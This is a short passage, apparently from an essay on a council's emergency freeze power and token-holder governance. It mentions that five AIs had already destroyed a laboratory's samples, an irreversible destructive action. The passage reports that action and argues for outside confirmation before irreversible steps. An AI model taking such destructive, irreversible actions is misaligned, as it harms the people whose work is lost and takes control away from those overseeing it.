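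Both freezes may have been right, but the council extended its own emergency power by using it, and this was easy because the results were popular. Token holders can remove the power, but a constitutional change normally takes at least 42 days. That is soon enough to prevent the next freeze, but too late to help a laboratory whose samples five AIs had already destroyed. Someone outside the group would have to confirm the category before the equipment carried out an irreversible step.
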